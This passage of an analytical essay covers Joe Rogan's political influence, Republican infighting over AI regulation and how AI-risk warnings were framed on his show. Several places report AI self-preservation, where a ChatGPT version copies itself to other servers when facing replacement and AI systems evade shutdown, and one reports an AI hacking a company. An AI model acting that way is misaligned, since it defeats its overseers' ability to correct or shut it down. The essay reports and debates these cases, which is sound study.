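The two teams measured different things. The NYU scale measures traditional ideology, such as whether the government should do more for the poor or leave people to look after themselves. Ash's populism labels depend largely on whom a speaker blames. An audience could therefore hear many liberal remarks and many right-populist ones, even from the same guest. For example, a guest might say that everyone deserves health care and that public health officials lied to ordinary Americans. The first remark is liberal on the NYU scale. The second is right-populist under Ash's labels and might not count as ideological on the NYU scale.

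Averaging by episode also gives every episode equal weight, however many people watched it and however well they remember it. If Rogan and a comedian make a few sympathetic remarks about welfare in three hours of talk, that episode counts as left of center, and it counts as much as his interview with Trump. An endorsement on the eve of an election may matter far more to voters than a dozen mild comments about health care, but an average isn't designed to show that.

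Ash's team described a change over more than a decade, while the NYU analysis covered one year, so it couldn't show whether the show had been further left before. Their findings for 2024 differ less than they first seem to. Good Authority reports clusters of conservative episodes around the election, when Ash's team found right populism at its peak. Ash's team also found that the show's dominant slant often flipped between left and right from one episode to the next.

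The NYU result weakens one possible explanation of Rogan's influence, that a steady supply of conservative argument gradually persuades listeners. If the show changed votes in 2024, it probably did so through a few memorable signals about people and institutions, heard alongside a good deal of liberal opinion. Listeners would hear warnings about AI amid the same mix of political views.

### Rogan's break with Trump

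Rogan's signals became much clearer in the last days of the 2024 campaign. USSC, an Australian center for the study of the United States, recounts that Trump, JD Vance and Elon Musk appeared on the show one after another, and that Rogan then endorsed the Republican ticket. His later criticism of the administration makes it possible to test whether listeners would follow him away from Trump.

Roy and Sabgir examined 224 statements about immigration on the show from January 2025 to January 2026, with two people coding each one. Of the 153 statements from 2025, 57% were hostile to immigrants or supportive of Trump, and 18% were sympathetic to immigrants or critical of him. In the first three months, the statements were almost entirely on Trump's side. From April, the discussion gradually became more mixed, and Rogan himself became more critical. As in Ash's study, the totals include what guests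 said.

*Every Time Joe Rogan Broke With Donald Trump in 2026* (Cartwright, 2026) lists the main occasions when Rogan criticized the administration that year. In January he asked whether immigration agents were going to be "the Gestapo." In March he called the war with Iran "so insane based on what he ran on" and described many of Trump's supporters as dorks. In June he warned that a future ruler could misuse the precedent of masked police on American streets. By September he was saying that, apart from having helped Trump, "I've been left-wing my whole life."

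Rogan hasn't rejected everything Trump has done. *Joe Rogan Issues Warning to Trump After Midterm Losses* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that he still praised the administration's handling of the border after the Republicans' heavy losses in the November midterms. He also complained that people take podcasters' political opinions too seriously.

Many young men have turned against Trump over the same period. Just over half of young men voted for him in 2024. By the fall of 2026, seven in ten men aged 18 to 29 disapproved of his performance, according to New York Times/Siena polling quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Is Losing Young Men Who Voted for Him* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Has Lost Young Men* (2026) reports a September poll by Cygnal in which men aged 18 to 30 who were determined to vote preferred a generic Democratic candidate for Congress by 57% to 40%. But only a third of the men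 polled were extremely determined to vote.

None of these polls separated Rogan's listeners from other young men, and other factors could explain the trend without his criticism. Scribner reports that economic pressures and the Iran war had become major concerns for young men. Trump's approval among young voters overall fell from 40% in January 2025 to 19% in April 2026, then recovered to 28% in June. Rogan made a similar point after the midterms, saying "they didn't just lose the podcast bros, they lost most of the country."

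In polling cited by Cartwright, Rogan's favorability among young men also fell, to 42% by October 2026. This weakens the idea that they were following him away from Trump, though the young men who disliked him may not have been listeners. Some could have been Trump supporters who resented Rogan's criticism, and others former Trump supporters who still blamed Rogan for the endorsement. A pollster would have to interview the same listeners before and after Rogan's break with Trump to find out whether they followed him.

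The 2028 presidential primaries could provide a better test if Rogan backs a candidate. Researchers could then repeat the UFC comparison to see whether young men near the events move toward that candidate's party. The 2026 primaries are less useful because Trump wasn't on the ballot, and Ash's team found no effect in earlier primaries without Sanders or Trump.

### If listeners do move with Rogan

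If some listeners take political cues from Rogan, his reaction to an AI warning could matter more to them than the guest's party. They might give a fair hearing to a Democrat he treated as honest but not to a Republican he mocked. This would complicate the comparison of two senators, because a listener's response could reflect Rogan's opinion of each senator and have little to do with party.

If the voting results are right, votes shifted when a particular candidate was running but not in other primaries from the same period. Listeners may have followed Rogan toward a person without adopting a wider set of beliefs, so the results don't show that he could make his audience more or less afraid of AI. The closest equivalent for AI would be a bill or politician that Rogan named and supported. He might win support for the bill without changing listeners' views of the danger.

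A public disagreement between Rogan and Trump over a specific AI law would be especially useful for telling whether Republican listeners were following the host or their party's leader, because they should side with whichever man they follow.

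## How the American right divided over rules for AI

Republican listeners can follow their party on AI rules only if the party has a clear position. In 2024 its clear position was that federal rules for AI were Joe Biden's idea and Donald Trump would get rid of them. By the end of 2026, some of Trump's most loyal supporters wanted stricter rules than Biden had imposed, while one of Trump's main advisers accused the largest AI companies of seeking rules for their own benefit.

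### Biden's order and "woke" AI

Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required companies developing the most powerful AI models to notify the government and report their safety test results. The order also directed agencies to guard against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and housing. It didn't let the government block a model's release. Biden's administration also asked Congress for legislation, but Congress imposed no rules, according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

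In their 2024 platform, Republicans accused Biden's order of imposing left-wing ideas on AI and promised to support development rooted in free speech. They suspected that "safety" rules would come to restrict opinions as well as dangers. Google had given them an example that February, when its Gemini model produced images of America's founders as people of other races, and it soon suspended the feature. No federal rule had required those images, so they reflected Google's choices more than Biden's order.

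MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group, recounts a different argument from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has been a guest on Rogan's show. He said Biden officials planned to block AI startups and leave two or three companies under tight federal control. If that was the plan, officials could have influenced what most chatbots told people by pressuring those few firms. However, the claim rests on Andreessen's own account of conversations with officials.

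Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That July he published an AI Action Plan meant to speed up development and reduce federal scrutiny. Goldman (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* that "woke AI" was a theme of the launch. In one of the orders he signed, Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. So the administration was willing to use federal power to influence what chatbots say, at least when the government was the customer.

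### Two failed attempts to override the states

With no federal AI law in place, states wrote their own. Many Republican leaders wanted *preemption*, a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing AI laws. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The 99 included Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban but voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, so the count overstates the opposition.

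By November, Republican leaders were trying again to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt failed too. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing two of his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*). The order put pressure on states, but a president can't cancel state laws by himself. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption.

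Several rival plans followed. Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, sent Congress a nine-part proposal for federal rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who had helped defeat the first ban, offered a large bill and named it after Trump. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would override state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

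Preemption made it harder to tell which side a speaker was on. Both parties include people who want the federal government to regulate AI and people who want to leave it to the states. A conservative could oppose Trump's plan in the name of states' rights, and a company could support a federal law mainly to escape stricter laws in California.

### David Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz

The best-known Republican opponent of new AI rules is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's "AI and crypto czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. His main argument is that the country that leads in AI will gain a lasting advantage, and that American companies could lose their lead to China while waiting for permission to release their products. He thinks state laws make this worse, and in January 2026 he worried aloud about "1,200 different AI laws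 in the states" (Fortune (2026)). A large company can hire lawyers to deal with conflicting laws, but a new one may not be able to afford to.

Sacks blames public fear of AI largely on effective altruists. Their movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members consider AI a threat to humanity. He has accused Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, of paying for a propaganda campaign. His evidence was polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms (Fortune (2025)). The two countries differ in too many other ways for this gap to show what effect the funding had.

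His own side also spends heavily. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund. It supports candidates of both parties who favor light regulation and opposes those it considers hostile to the industry (Fortune (2025)).

### Josh Hawley and Humans First

The other camp thinks Trump has sided with the wrong people. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, argues that AI will replace workers and give more power to people who already have too much. Toscano and Stone quote his statement that AI is working "to install a rich and powerful elite." Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast, calls technology billionaires "broligarchs" and believes dislike of them unites "the populist left and right" (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025)).

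In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter calling for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous models before release. Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter. Their best argument was a comparison with nuclear power and aviation, where the government doesn't leave safety to the manufacturer. They reasoned that a model deserved similar care if it could help someone design a biological weapon or break into a power grid. They blamed "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

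The group's leaders have strong conservative credentials. Its chair, Amy Kremer, co-founded Women for Trump, and Joe Allen, a senior fellow, covered AI for Bannon's podcast. Allen also argues that Christians should reject the hope of using technology to transcend the human condition (Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*). Kremer has publicly rejected Rogan's "crazy hope" that AI might take over parts of government (Scribner, 2026, *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*).

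Other conservatives have called the group left-wing despite these credentials. Sacks described it as "a censorship power play" (NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*). In *Fake MAGA?*, published by the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien accused it of using a "leftist network" to organize protests against data centers. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) raised the possibility that Kremer was the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement that effective altruists had started. Listeners who had read these articles might not place Kremer on the right, even though she is a longtime Trump supporter.

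### Trump's order on testing new models

In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding ways into computer systems that the company limited access to it. Federal officials then drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the idea.

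Trump postponed the signing on May 21, when executives were already traveling to the ceremony. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all called him to object, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. The second fear is serious for conservatives who remember Biden's order, since a Democratic president would inherit whatever Trump built.

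Less than two weeks later, Trump signed a weaker version that cut the review period to 30 days. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Hours afterward, Hawley told an audience of about 500 people, including administration officials, that Republicans should protect workers from AI. He avoided criticizing Trump, but The Dispatch read the speech as an implicit attack on Vice President JD Vance and his ties to Silicon Valley investors.

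The administration soon went beyond the order. Later in June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for a couple of weeks, and asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Sacks warned on X that the country would depart from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). Some AI executives who had supported Trump hoping for less regulation now wanted formal rules, because they found the improvised ones worse than anything Biden had proposed (The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026)).

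### The laboratories ask for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He argued that one company couldn't solve the problem by stopping alone, so democratic governments should coordinate safety standards and negotiate with countries such as China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They included Musk's xAI, although Musk had lobbied against voluntary testing in May.

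Trump refused to slow AI down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). He called the warnings about AI a hoax and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president."

His point about China is a serious objection to any plan in which only American companies slow down. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's proposal, which included talks with China, though nobody knows whether China would agree to a slowdown or honor one. Trump's own government had withdrawn two models from the market in June, so it evidently accepted that some dangers justify a delay.

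Some Republicans in Congress didn't follow him. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to propose requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems, and Hawley had just opened an investigation into OpenAI after its AI hacked another company. But the Associated Press described Democrats as pressing for a stronger response overall, and Bernie Sanders was arranging an expert briefing for senators. Sanders and Bannon were due to speak at the same AI conference in Washington that week.

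### The charge of "regulatory capture"

Sacks replied to Amodei with an accusation of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. He had accused Anthropic of the same thing in the spring, though he acknowledged that its motives might be ideological.

The argument depends on fixed costs. If audits and paperwork cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily pay, but a startup with $10 million could not. The rule would protect the large company from competition even if its executives sincerely wanted to make AI safer. When Amodei published a more detailed plan on November 30, Sacks again objected that big laboratories could absorb the costs but businesses building small custom models could not (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

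Congress could avoid much of this problem by regulating only the largest models, as Biden's reporting requirement did. Small models can also be dangerous, though, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. Exempting small developers would therefore protect competition but sacrifice some safety.

Sacks also disputed that companies need the government's help to slow down. He argued that the leading laboratories are the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He rejected their request for an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel." He thought the threat of lawsuits already gave them reason to be careful (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, so they may do little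 to prevent an accident too large for any company to pay for.

Trump and Sacks also disagreed about what the rules would do to the companies. Trump asked why industry leaders would request regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." Sacks thought the rules would benefit the big companies. Both men used their argument to question the executives' honesty, but neither argument shows that the danger is imaginary. A company can profit from a true warning, and Sacks said he would support a lab that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening.

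People on the right used David Sacks's argument to oppose regulation while attacking powerful companies. Bolt (2026) adopted it in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, an article for the conservative site Townhall that called the companies "Big AI."

The companies' later behavior made them easier to distrust. They signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on September 29. Anthropic then proposed a federal bill that included preemption, which it had broadly opposed. The company maintained that it opposed preemption only when there were no strict federal rules. A senior employee later retreated from parts of the bill. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Republican senator Bernie Moreno had complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary." Democrats were critical too. Representative Ro Khanna, sounding much like Bannon, told Curi that people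 couldn't trust billionaires to keep them safe.

### What a call for rules now signals

By late 2026, a demand for the government to check AI models before release could come from almost any side:

| Proposal | What companies would have to do before release | Could the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Report safety test results | No |
| Humans First letter, May 2026 | Pass mandatory testing | Yes |
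| Trump's order, June 2026 | Nothing, as review is voluntary | No |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Complete risk assessments and independent audits | Yes |

The Trump supporters who signed the Humans First letter wanted the government to have a power that Biden's order never gave it. Amodei wanted the government to have that power too, but he and the signers would blame different people for the danger, since he runs one of the companies the letter was aimed at.

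A right-leaning listener could therefore hear the same proposal as populist if it came from Bannon, as left-wing if it came from Sanders, and as a large company protecting itself if it came from Amodei. Humans First attacks big technology companies and calls for regulation in the same letter, while Sacks attacks some of the same companies for wanting regulation. A listener's enthusiasm for an attack on AI companies would fit either camp, so it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a new law.

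It is also hard to tell from Trump's record whether Republicans follow their leader. He revoked Biden's order. Later, in about four months, amid new models and security scares, he postponed his own order, signed a weaker one, withdrew two models and then rejected a slowdown.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh (2026), in *AI*), and their committee chairs will then decide which AI bills advance. If Trump opposes those bills, mandatory testing could again look like a Democratic idea, even though Bannon and his allies asked Trump for it.

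## How AI warnings were put to listeners on the show

Rogan's listeners have heard about the dangers of AI from a venture capitalist, a computer scientist and two national-security consultants, and often from Rogan himself. These speakers disagreed about who was at fault and what anyone should do about it. Eight passages from 2023 to 2026 give an idea of the range:

| Date and guest | Who speaks | Who or what they blame | Remedy | Rogan's response |
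|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023, Lex Fridman | Rogan | "AI people" and "wacky coders" | None | Scared, but half joking |
| November 2024, Marc Andreessen | Andreessen | Biden's officials | Less federal control | Seemed to agree, in one listener's view |
| April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris | The Harrises | Chinese spies and poorly protected laboratories | Much tighter security | Made a similar point about China himself in July |
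| June 2025, Jesse Michels | Both men | AI systems, and a plan to ban state AI laws | Expert review of breakthroughs | Appalled by the ban |
| July 2025, Roman Yampolskiy | Mostly Yampolskiy | AI companies and the money they offer | A slowdown until AI is safer | Believed him and called Sam Altman evasive |
| 2026, on a "digital god" | Rogan | A "select few" who might control it | None | Worried |
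| September 2026, Carlo Rovelli | Rogan | Human leaders, for starting wars | Let AI take over some decisions | Hopeful, but also horrified |
| September 2026, Sam Morril | Rogan | AI systems that break into websites | None | "I think we're in trouble" |

These passages aren't a random sample of the show, so they can't show how common each kind of warning is. Journalists also tend to quote Rogan at his most frightened. Most importantly, a broadcast shows only what Rogan and his guests said, and listeners may have taken it quite differently.

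The exact wording of the warnings is sometimes uncertain. Speak's *#2345*, a machine transcript of the Yampolskiy episode, has "PDO" where he evidently said "p(doom)," researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. In the transcript he attributes an estimate of 30% to AI executives, but Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* gives it as "20 to 30 percent."

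### Blaming the companies

In early 2023, months before Biden signed his executive order on AI, Rogan greeted Fridman, a podcaster and AI researcher, by complaining that ChatGPT scared him and demanding to know what "your AI people" had done, according to Swell AI's *Transcript for #1934*. He was teasing a friend, and the complaint had no obvious connection to either political party.

Rogan was more serious in July 2025, when his guest was Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy believes that nobody can indefinitely control a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human. Rogan said Yampolskiy put the chance of disaster at 99.9%, and Yampolskiy didn't object.

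Rogan began by saying that people with money in AI told him it would be good for humanity, but that he would then hear someone like Yampolskiy and find himself believing the warning. About nine minutes in, he said of people who claimed they could control AI, "I feel like I'm being gaslit." He doubted that they believed it themselves.

Rogan judged the source by how much the speaker stood to earn and did not mention party. A listener who used the same rule would distrust a Republican investor in AI as much as a Democratic one.

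Yampolskiy mostly blamed the incentives. With "some training and some stock options," he said, people start to believe they can solve the problem. He admitted he would probably accept a $100 million offer from a laboratory himself. He also thought investors would replace a chief executive who stopped work because it was too dangerous, and the company would carry on.

Rogan's fear also came from reports about AI systems. He said that a version of ChatGPT had started uploading itself to other servers when it faced replacement, and had left messages for itself. He didn't mention that researchers had seen behavior like this in tests designed to provoke it. Still, if such reports worried him, he was responding at least partly to the danger itself.

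Yampolskiy argued that disaster is nearly certain, starting from a point he says his critics accept, that nobody can guarantee software is completely secure. People can live with this in ordinary software because, for example, a bank can replace a stolen credit card. With a superintelligent system, he argued, there might be no second chance. He said that if the system makes a billion decisions a minute and gets one in a billion wrong, it will make about one mistake a minute, and humanity will be in trouble within ten minutes.

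That conclusion needs another assumption, because a mistake is fatal only if it does enormous damage before anyone can correct it, and a system could make thousands of errors without making one like that. Rogan called the argument logical and didn't question this assumption. He also didn't challenge a claim that machine-learning experts put the risk at 30% in surveys. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, the median answer among 2,778 AI researchers was 5%.

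Yampolskiy's warning also included several political signals. He said "regular people" had the common sense to see that building superintelligence was a bad idea, while people at the laboratories had stock options. He warned that humanity might gradually surrender control to AI "without ever voting on it." TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Says OpenAI’s Sam Altman Comes Across Like He’s Running for President* quotes Yampolskiy's complaint that the laboratories were experimenting on 8 billion people without their consent. This populist rhetoric would suit the left as well as the right.

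Yampolskiy joked that AI companies worried most about a model using a racial slur, and he thought they had spent most of their resources on preventing it. He gave no evidence for this. Many Republicans already suspected that "AI safety" meant making chatbots "woke," and the joke let him talk about extinction while making fun of that kind of safety. He also separated his main concern from more immediate ones such as bias and election manipulation. A conservative listener could therefore accept his warning without feeling that they had switched political sides.

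In the first 40 minutes, Yampolskiy didn't mention a law or an agency. When Rogan said about 20 minutes in that the problem "must be confronted," he had accepted the danger without having to consider who would confront it. According to Speak's summary of the whole episode, Yampolskiy wanted to slow AI development until someone found reliable safety methods. He also called for international cooperation and suggested cash prizes for anyone who could prove a safety method worked. Governments would probably have to enforce a slowdown, but the summary includes no proposal for a regulator.

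Later in the episode Rogan talked about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had been a guest in 2023. He said interviewing Altman had been like talking to a politician during a presidential campaign, with every answer "vetted by a focus group." He expected Altman to have gone straight back to building a "monster" that would destroy the human race. He also complained of "deception" about how much money Altman was making from OpenAI.

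Rogan added that Altman seemed a "very nice guy" and that, unlike Elon Musk, he had nothing against him. He objected mainly to Altman's guarded manner. Calling Altman a politician was a nonpartisan insult, and it fits an audience that distrusts powerful people in general. It would be an odd insult from someone who thought one party's politicians were much more honest than the other's.

### Blaming the government

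On the show shortly after the 2024 election, Andreessen warned listeners about a very different threat. He presented Biden's AI policy as a plan for government control. His remedy was to scrap the plan, which Trump's victory had just made likely.

In *Joe Rogan on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael_2358 (2025) recalled getting the impression that Rogan agreed with Andreessen. This is one listener's memory, but it would make sense. Rogan had endorsed Trump only weeks earlier, and a story about officials quietly taking over a technology would appeal to anyone with a low opinion of institutions.

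In the July 2025 episode, Rogan named Andreessen as one of the people who had told him that fear of AI was "fear mongering." He said he had tried hard to listen to the optimists and had felt better for a while, but their case "doesn't resonate." Rogan may have trusted Andreessen's account of Biden's plans, but he doubted him on how dangerous AI was.

Andreessen returned in May 2026. *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), his firm's summary of the conversation, gives his view that AI will be "overwhelmingly positive" in the long run despite growing public fear of automation and surveillance. He described AI more as adding to people's abilities than as replacing them. Shortform's *#2501*, a machine summary of the same episode, adds that the two men discussed how regulation stops companies from building nuclear power plants and data centers,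 and how proposed taxes on assets in California are leading rich people to leave the state.

In this conversation, the men attributed the harm to having too little AI and blamed regulators and progressive politicians. That should appeal to a right-leaning audience if listeners judge warnings by political side. But the men also described Flock and ShotSpotter, systems that help the police track cars and detect gunfire, as successful at solving crimes despite privacy objections. Some listeners who had welcomed Andreessen's 2024 warning about government control may have been uncomfortable with technology that lets the police watch more people.

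Bernie Sanders presented a left-wing version of the problem on the show in June 2025. Speak's *#2341* summarizes a discussion of job losses from automation, a shorter workweek and the difficulty of finding meaning without work. Sanders also argued for more worker ownership and for public funding of elections to reduce the influence of big money.

Rogan did worry about government overreach in that conversation, but the summary connects this to climate policy and his concern that people would exploit the issue. If he had distrusted every proposal from a left-wing senator, the discussion of AI and jobs would have been an obvious place to show it. However, a short machine summary could easily have missed a skeptical remark. Rogan had also supported Sanders for president in 2020, so Sanders is a poor stand-in for Democrats in general.

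### The ban on state AI laws

The June 3, 2025, episode with Michels is the best evidence that calls for regulation don't automatically put Rogan off. Michael_2358 described Rogan as "astonished and appalled" by House Republicans' proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Rogan had supported their party in the election seven months earlier, but he attacked them for trying to prevent regulation.

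Michels came on mainly to discuss UFOs, and AI took up about 12 minutes near the start. Shortform's *#2331* reports that Rogan talked about AI systems that copied themselves to avoid a shutdown and communicated in languages people couldn't follow. He also worried that people online could no longer tell humans from bots. Michels feared that a future AI might trade on the markets, build up wealth and gain control over the economy. He proposed that a panel of experts review important breakthroughs.

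Shortform doesn't mention Rogan objecting to an expert panel, though it sounds like the kind of elite control his audience would be expected to resent. He instead brought up the ban on state laws and the need for oversight. Michels may have been an unusually good messenger for the idea. Much of his conversation with Rogan was about technology that officials had supposedly hidden from the public, so listeners were unlikely to mistake him for a spokesman for the authorities.

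Both accounts of the episode paraphrase Rogan's reaction, and "appalled" is Michael_2358's word. Many effective altruists want stronger AI rules, so someone posting on their forum might have been especially pleased to find an ally in Rogan, who may have been less indignant than the post suggests. However, Shortform's automated summary also describes him as concerned about the ban.

His reasons for objecting are less clear. He may have thought AI was too dangerous to leave alone for ten years. He may have resented politicians in Washington telling the states what to do, or assumed that technology companies had bought themselves a favor. The last two reasons fit a general distrust of powerful institutions, and he could have held either without being enthusiastic about regulation. In each case, though, he was more bothered by a lack of rules than by the prospect of having them.

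Michael_2358 was surprised that Rogan hadn't connected the ban with Andreessen, and guessed that Andreessen's fellow investors had got it into the bill. The omission is important because it may have left listeners unsure whom to blame. If Rogan had said that Trump's allies wanted the ban and Democrats opposed it, some Republican listeners might have defended it. The episode is good evidence that Rogan would criticize a Republican measure, but much weaker evidence of how his audience would respond to a partisan fight over it.

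### Blaming China

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI, gave a national-security warning on the show in April 2025. They argued that American laboratories were badly protected, that Chinese spies could steal their most valuable work, and that the laboratories needed much tighter security. In a report the State Department commissioned from them a year earlier, they had gone further and recommended that companies get federal permission to train the most powerful models.

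Licensing of this kind is close to what David Sacks fears. But a listener who would reject a federal agency set up to police misinformation might accept one that kept secrets from China. This warning is about a foreign enemy, and conservatives are used to giving the government broad powers in national defense.

Blaming China can just as easily support the opposite policy, as it does for Sacks. Two guests could both blame China and describe an equally serious threat, yet disagree completely about what Congress should do. Applause for either guest would therefore show little about which policy the audience preferred.

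In July, Rogan told Yampolskiy that if America doesn't build powerful AI, an enemy will, and that would be far worse. He concluded that this fear almost guarantees that everyone builds it. Yampolskiy compared the situation to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had stopped.

Yampolskiy agreed with the hawks about the near future. He said that whoever has the better AI will win a war, so it makes sense for a country to support its own military. But he thought this reasoning no longer holds once AI becomes superintelligent. If nobody can control it, it makes no difference whether Americans or Chinese people built it, and the conflict becomes "humanity versus AI."

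This answer only works for someone who already believes that superintelligence is uncontrollable. If the first country to build it has even a fair chance of controlling it, coming second might be disastrous, and the race makes sense again. Patriotism would make a listener take the race more seriously, but it couldn't settle the technical question of whether superintelligence can be controlled. Rogan called the outcome "inevitable," so he seemed to accept Yampolskiy's fear without much hope that countries would agree to stop.

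### Rogan's own remarks in 2026

In 2026 Rogan worried that a "select few" people could control a "digital god." The phrase "digital god" fits what he expects of AI. In a conversation with Bob Lazar, who says he worked on alien spacecraft at a secret government site, Rogan imagined a sentient AI running for a thousand years with unlimited computing power. He said it could "harness the power of the universe itself," and that perhaps this was what God was (Calf Kicker's *Joe Rogan on AI*).

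Lazar suggested that the officials who had kept alien technology secret for decades might have had good reason. He doubted that humanity was ready for what it was developing. This comes close to defending control by an elite, though Lazar is famous for claiming to expose government secrets. A serving intelligence official who made the same argument on the show could have expected a much colder reception.

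Listeners could take "select few" to mean AI executives, government officials or both, so people on the left and right could share the worry. The only remedy the phrase suggests is to spread power over AI more widely. Breaking up the companies might do this, as might letting anyone download the most advanced models, though the second idea would alarm many of the people who worry about extinction.

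Rogan also used a similar phrase to mock Trump. After Trump's account posted an AI-generated picture of him as Jesus in April, Rogan called the picture's creator "AI God." When a guest repeated Trump's explanation that the picture showed a doctor, Rogan played along and said this was what AI God called Jesus (The Daily Beast's *Joe Rogan Mocks Trump’s Idiotic Excuse for Jesus Post*).

In September Rogan told the physicist Carlo Rovelli about his "crazy hope" that people would eventually "farm off" parts of government to AI, including relations with other countries. He asked listeners to think of the disasters humans had already caused, and to imagine that all international conflicts ended as soon as AI governed the use of weapons. Scribner reported that Rogan also conceded that an AI takeover would be horrifying.

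Rogan had spent much of the year criticizing the war with Iran, so it isn't surprising that he compared human leaders unfavorably with AI. His remark complicates the idea that people who distrust institutions will naturally fear AI, because someone who thinks badly enough of politicians can see a machine that replaces them as an improvement. Amy Kremer of Humans First replied that AI has no conscience and no accountability to the American people, though Rogan might have objected that he had seen little accountability from current leaders either.

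Rogan's hope is hard to reconcile with his fear of a select few. Anyone who controlled the AI that ran foreign policy would hold enormous power, and an AI that nobody controlled is what Yampolskiy had warned him about. Rogan was thinking aloud and may not have been trying to resolve the conflict, but a listener could take away either the hope or the fear.

About two weeks later, Rogan was frightened again. West (2026), in *Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI*, reports that he compared AI to *1984*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* while talking to the comedian Sam Morril. He said people thought the trouble was still manageable because AI systems were only breaking into websites, "but what about when they take over the power grid?"

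The three comparisons describe different dangers. In *1984* an oppressive government watches everyone, and in the two films machines turn on humanity. By mentioning them together, Rogan gave both people who fear the state and people who fear the technology something to agree with. In the remarks West quotes, he didn't blame a party or a company or offer a remedy.

West links Rogan's alarm to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who had quit Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Coxon is well suited to an audience that trusts people who walk away from powerful organizations. However, West doesn't quote Rogan mentioning Coxon, and Rogan's example of AI breaking into websites suggests he was also reacting to the news.

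In the same month, Trump called warnings about AI a hoax, so a listener who followed both men would have heard the president dismiss the danger and Rogan say it was getting worse. They disagreed about the risk but had not yet disagreed about a law.

### Which rules Rogan objects to

Rogan clearly doesn't reject all regulation, or he would have welcomed the ban on state AI laws. He isn't against government action in general either, and in September 2025 he argued for a broad social safety net (Lichtenberg, 2025). He was also evidently willing to object when his own side tried to silence someone. He called conservatives "crazy" for celebrating the suspension of Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host whose network had taken him off the air over comments related to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

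A narrower explanation is that he objects to regulators he distrusts, especially if they might control what people can say. This would explain his apparent sympathy with Andreessen's story about the Biden administration and his dislike of a ban that protected AI companies from the states. The evidence for that sympathy is thin, though, since it depends on Michael_2358's impression.

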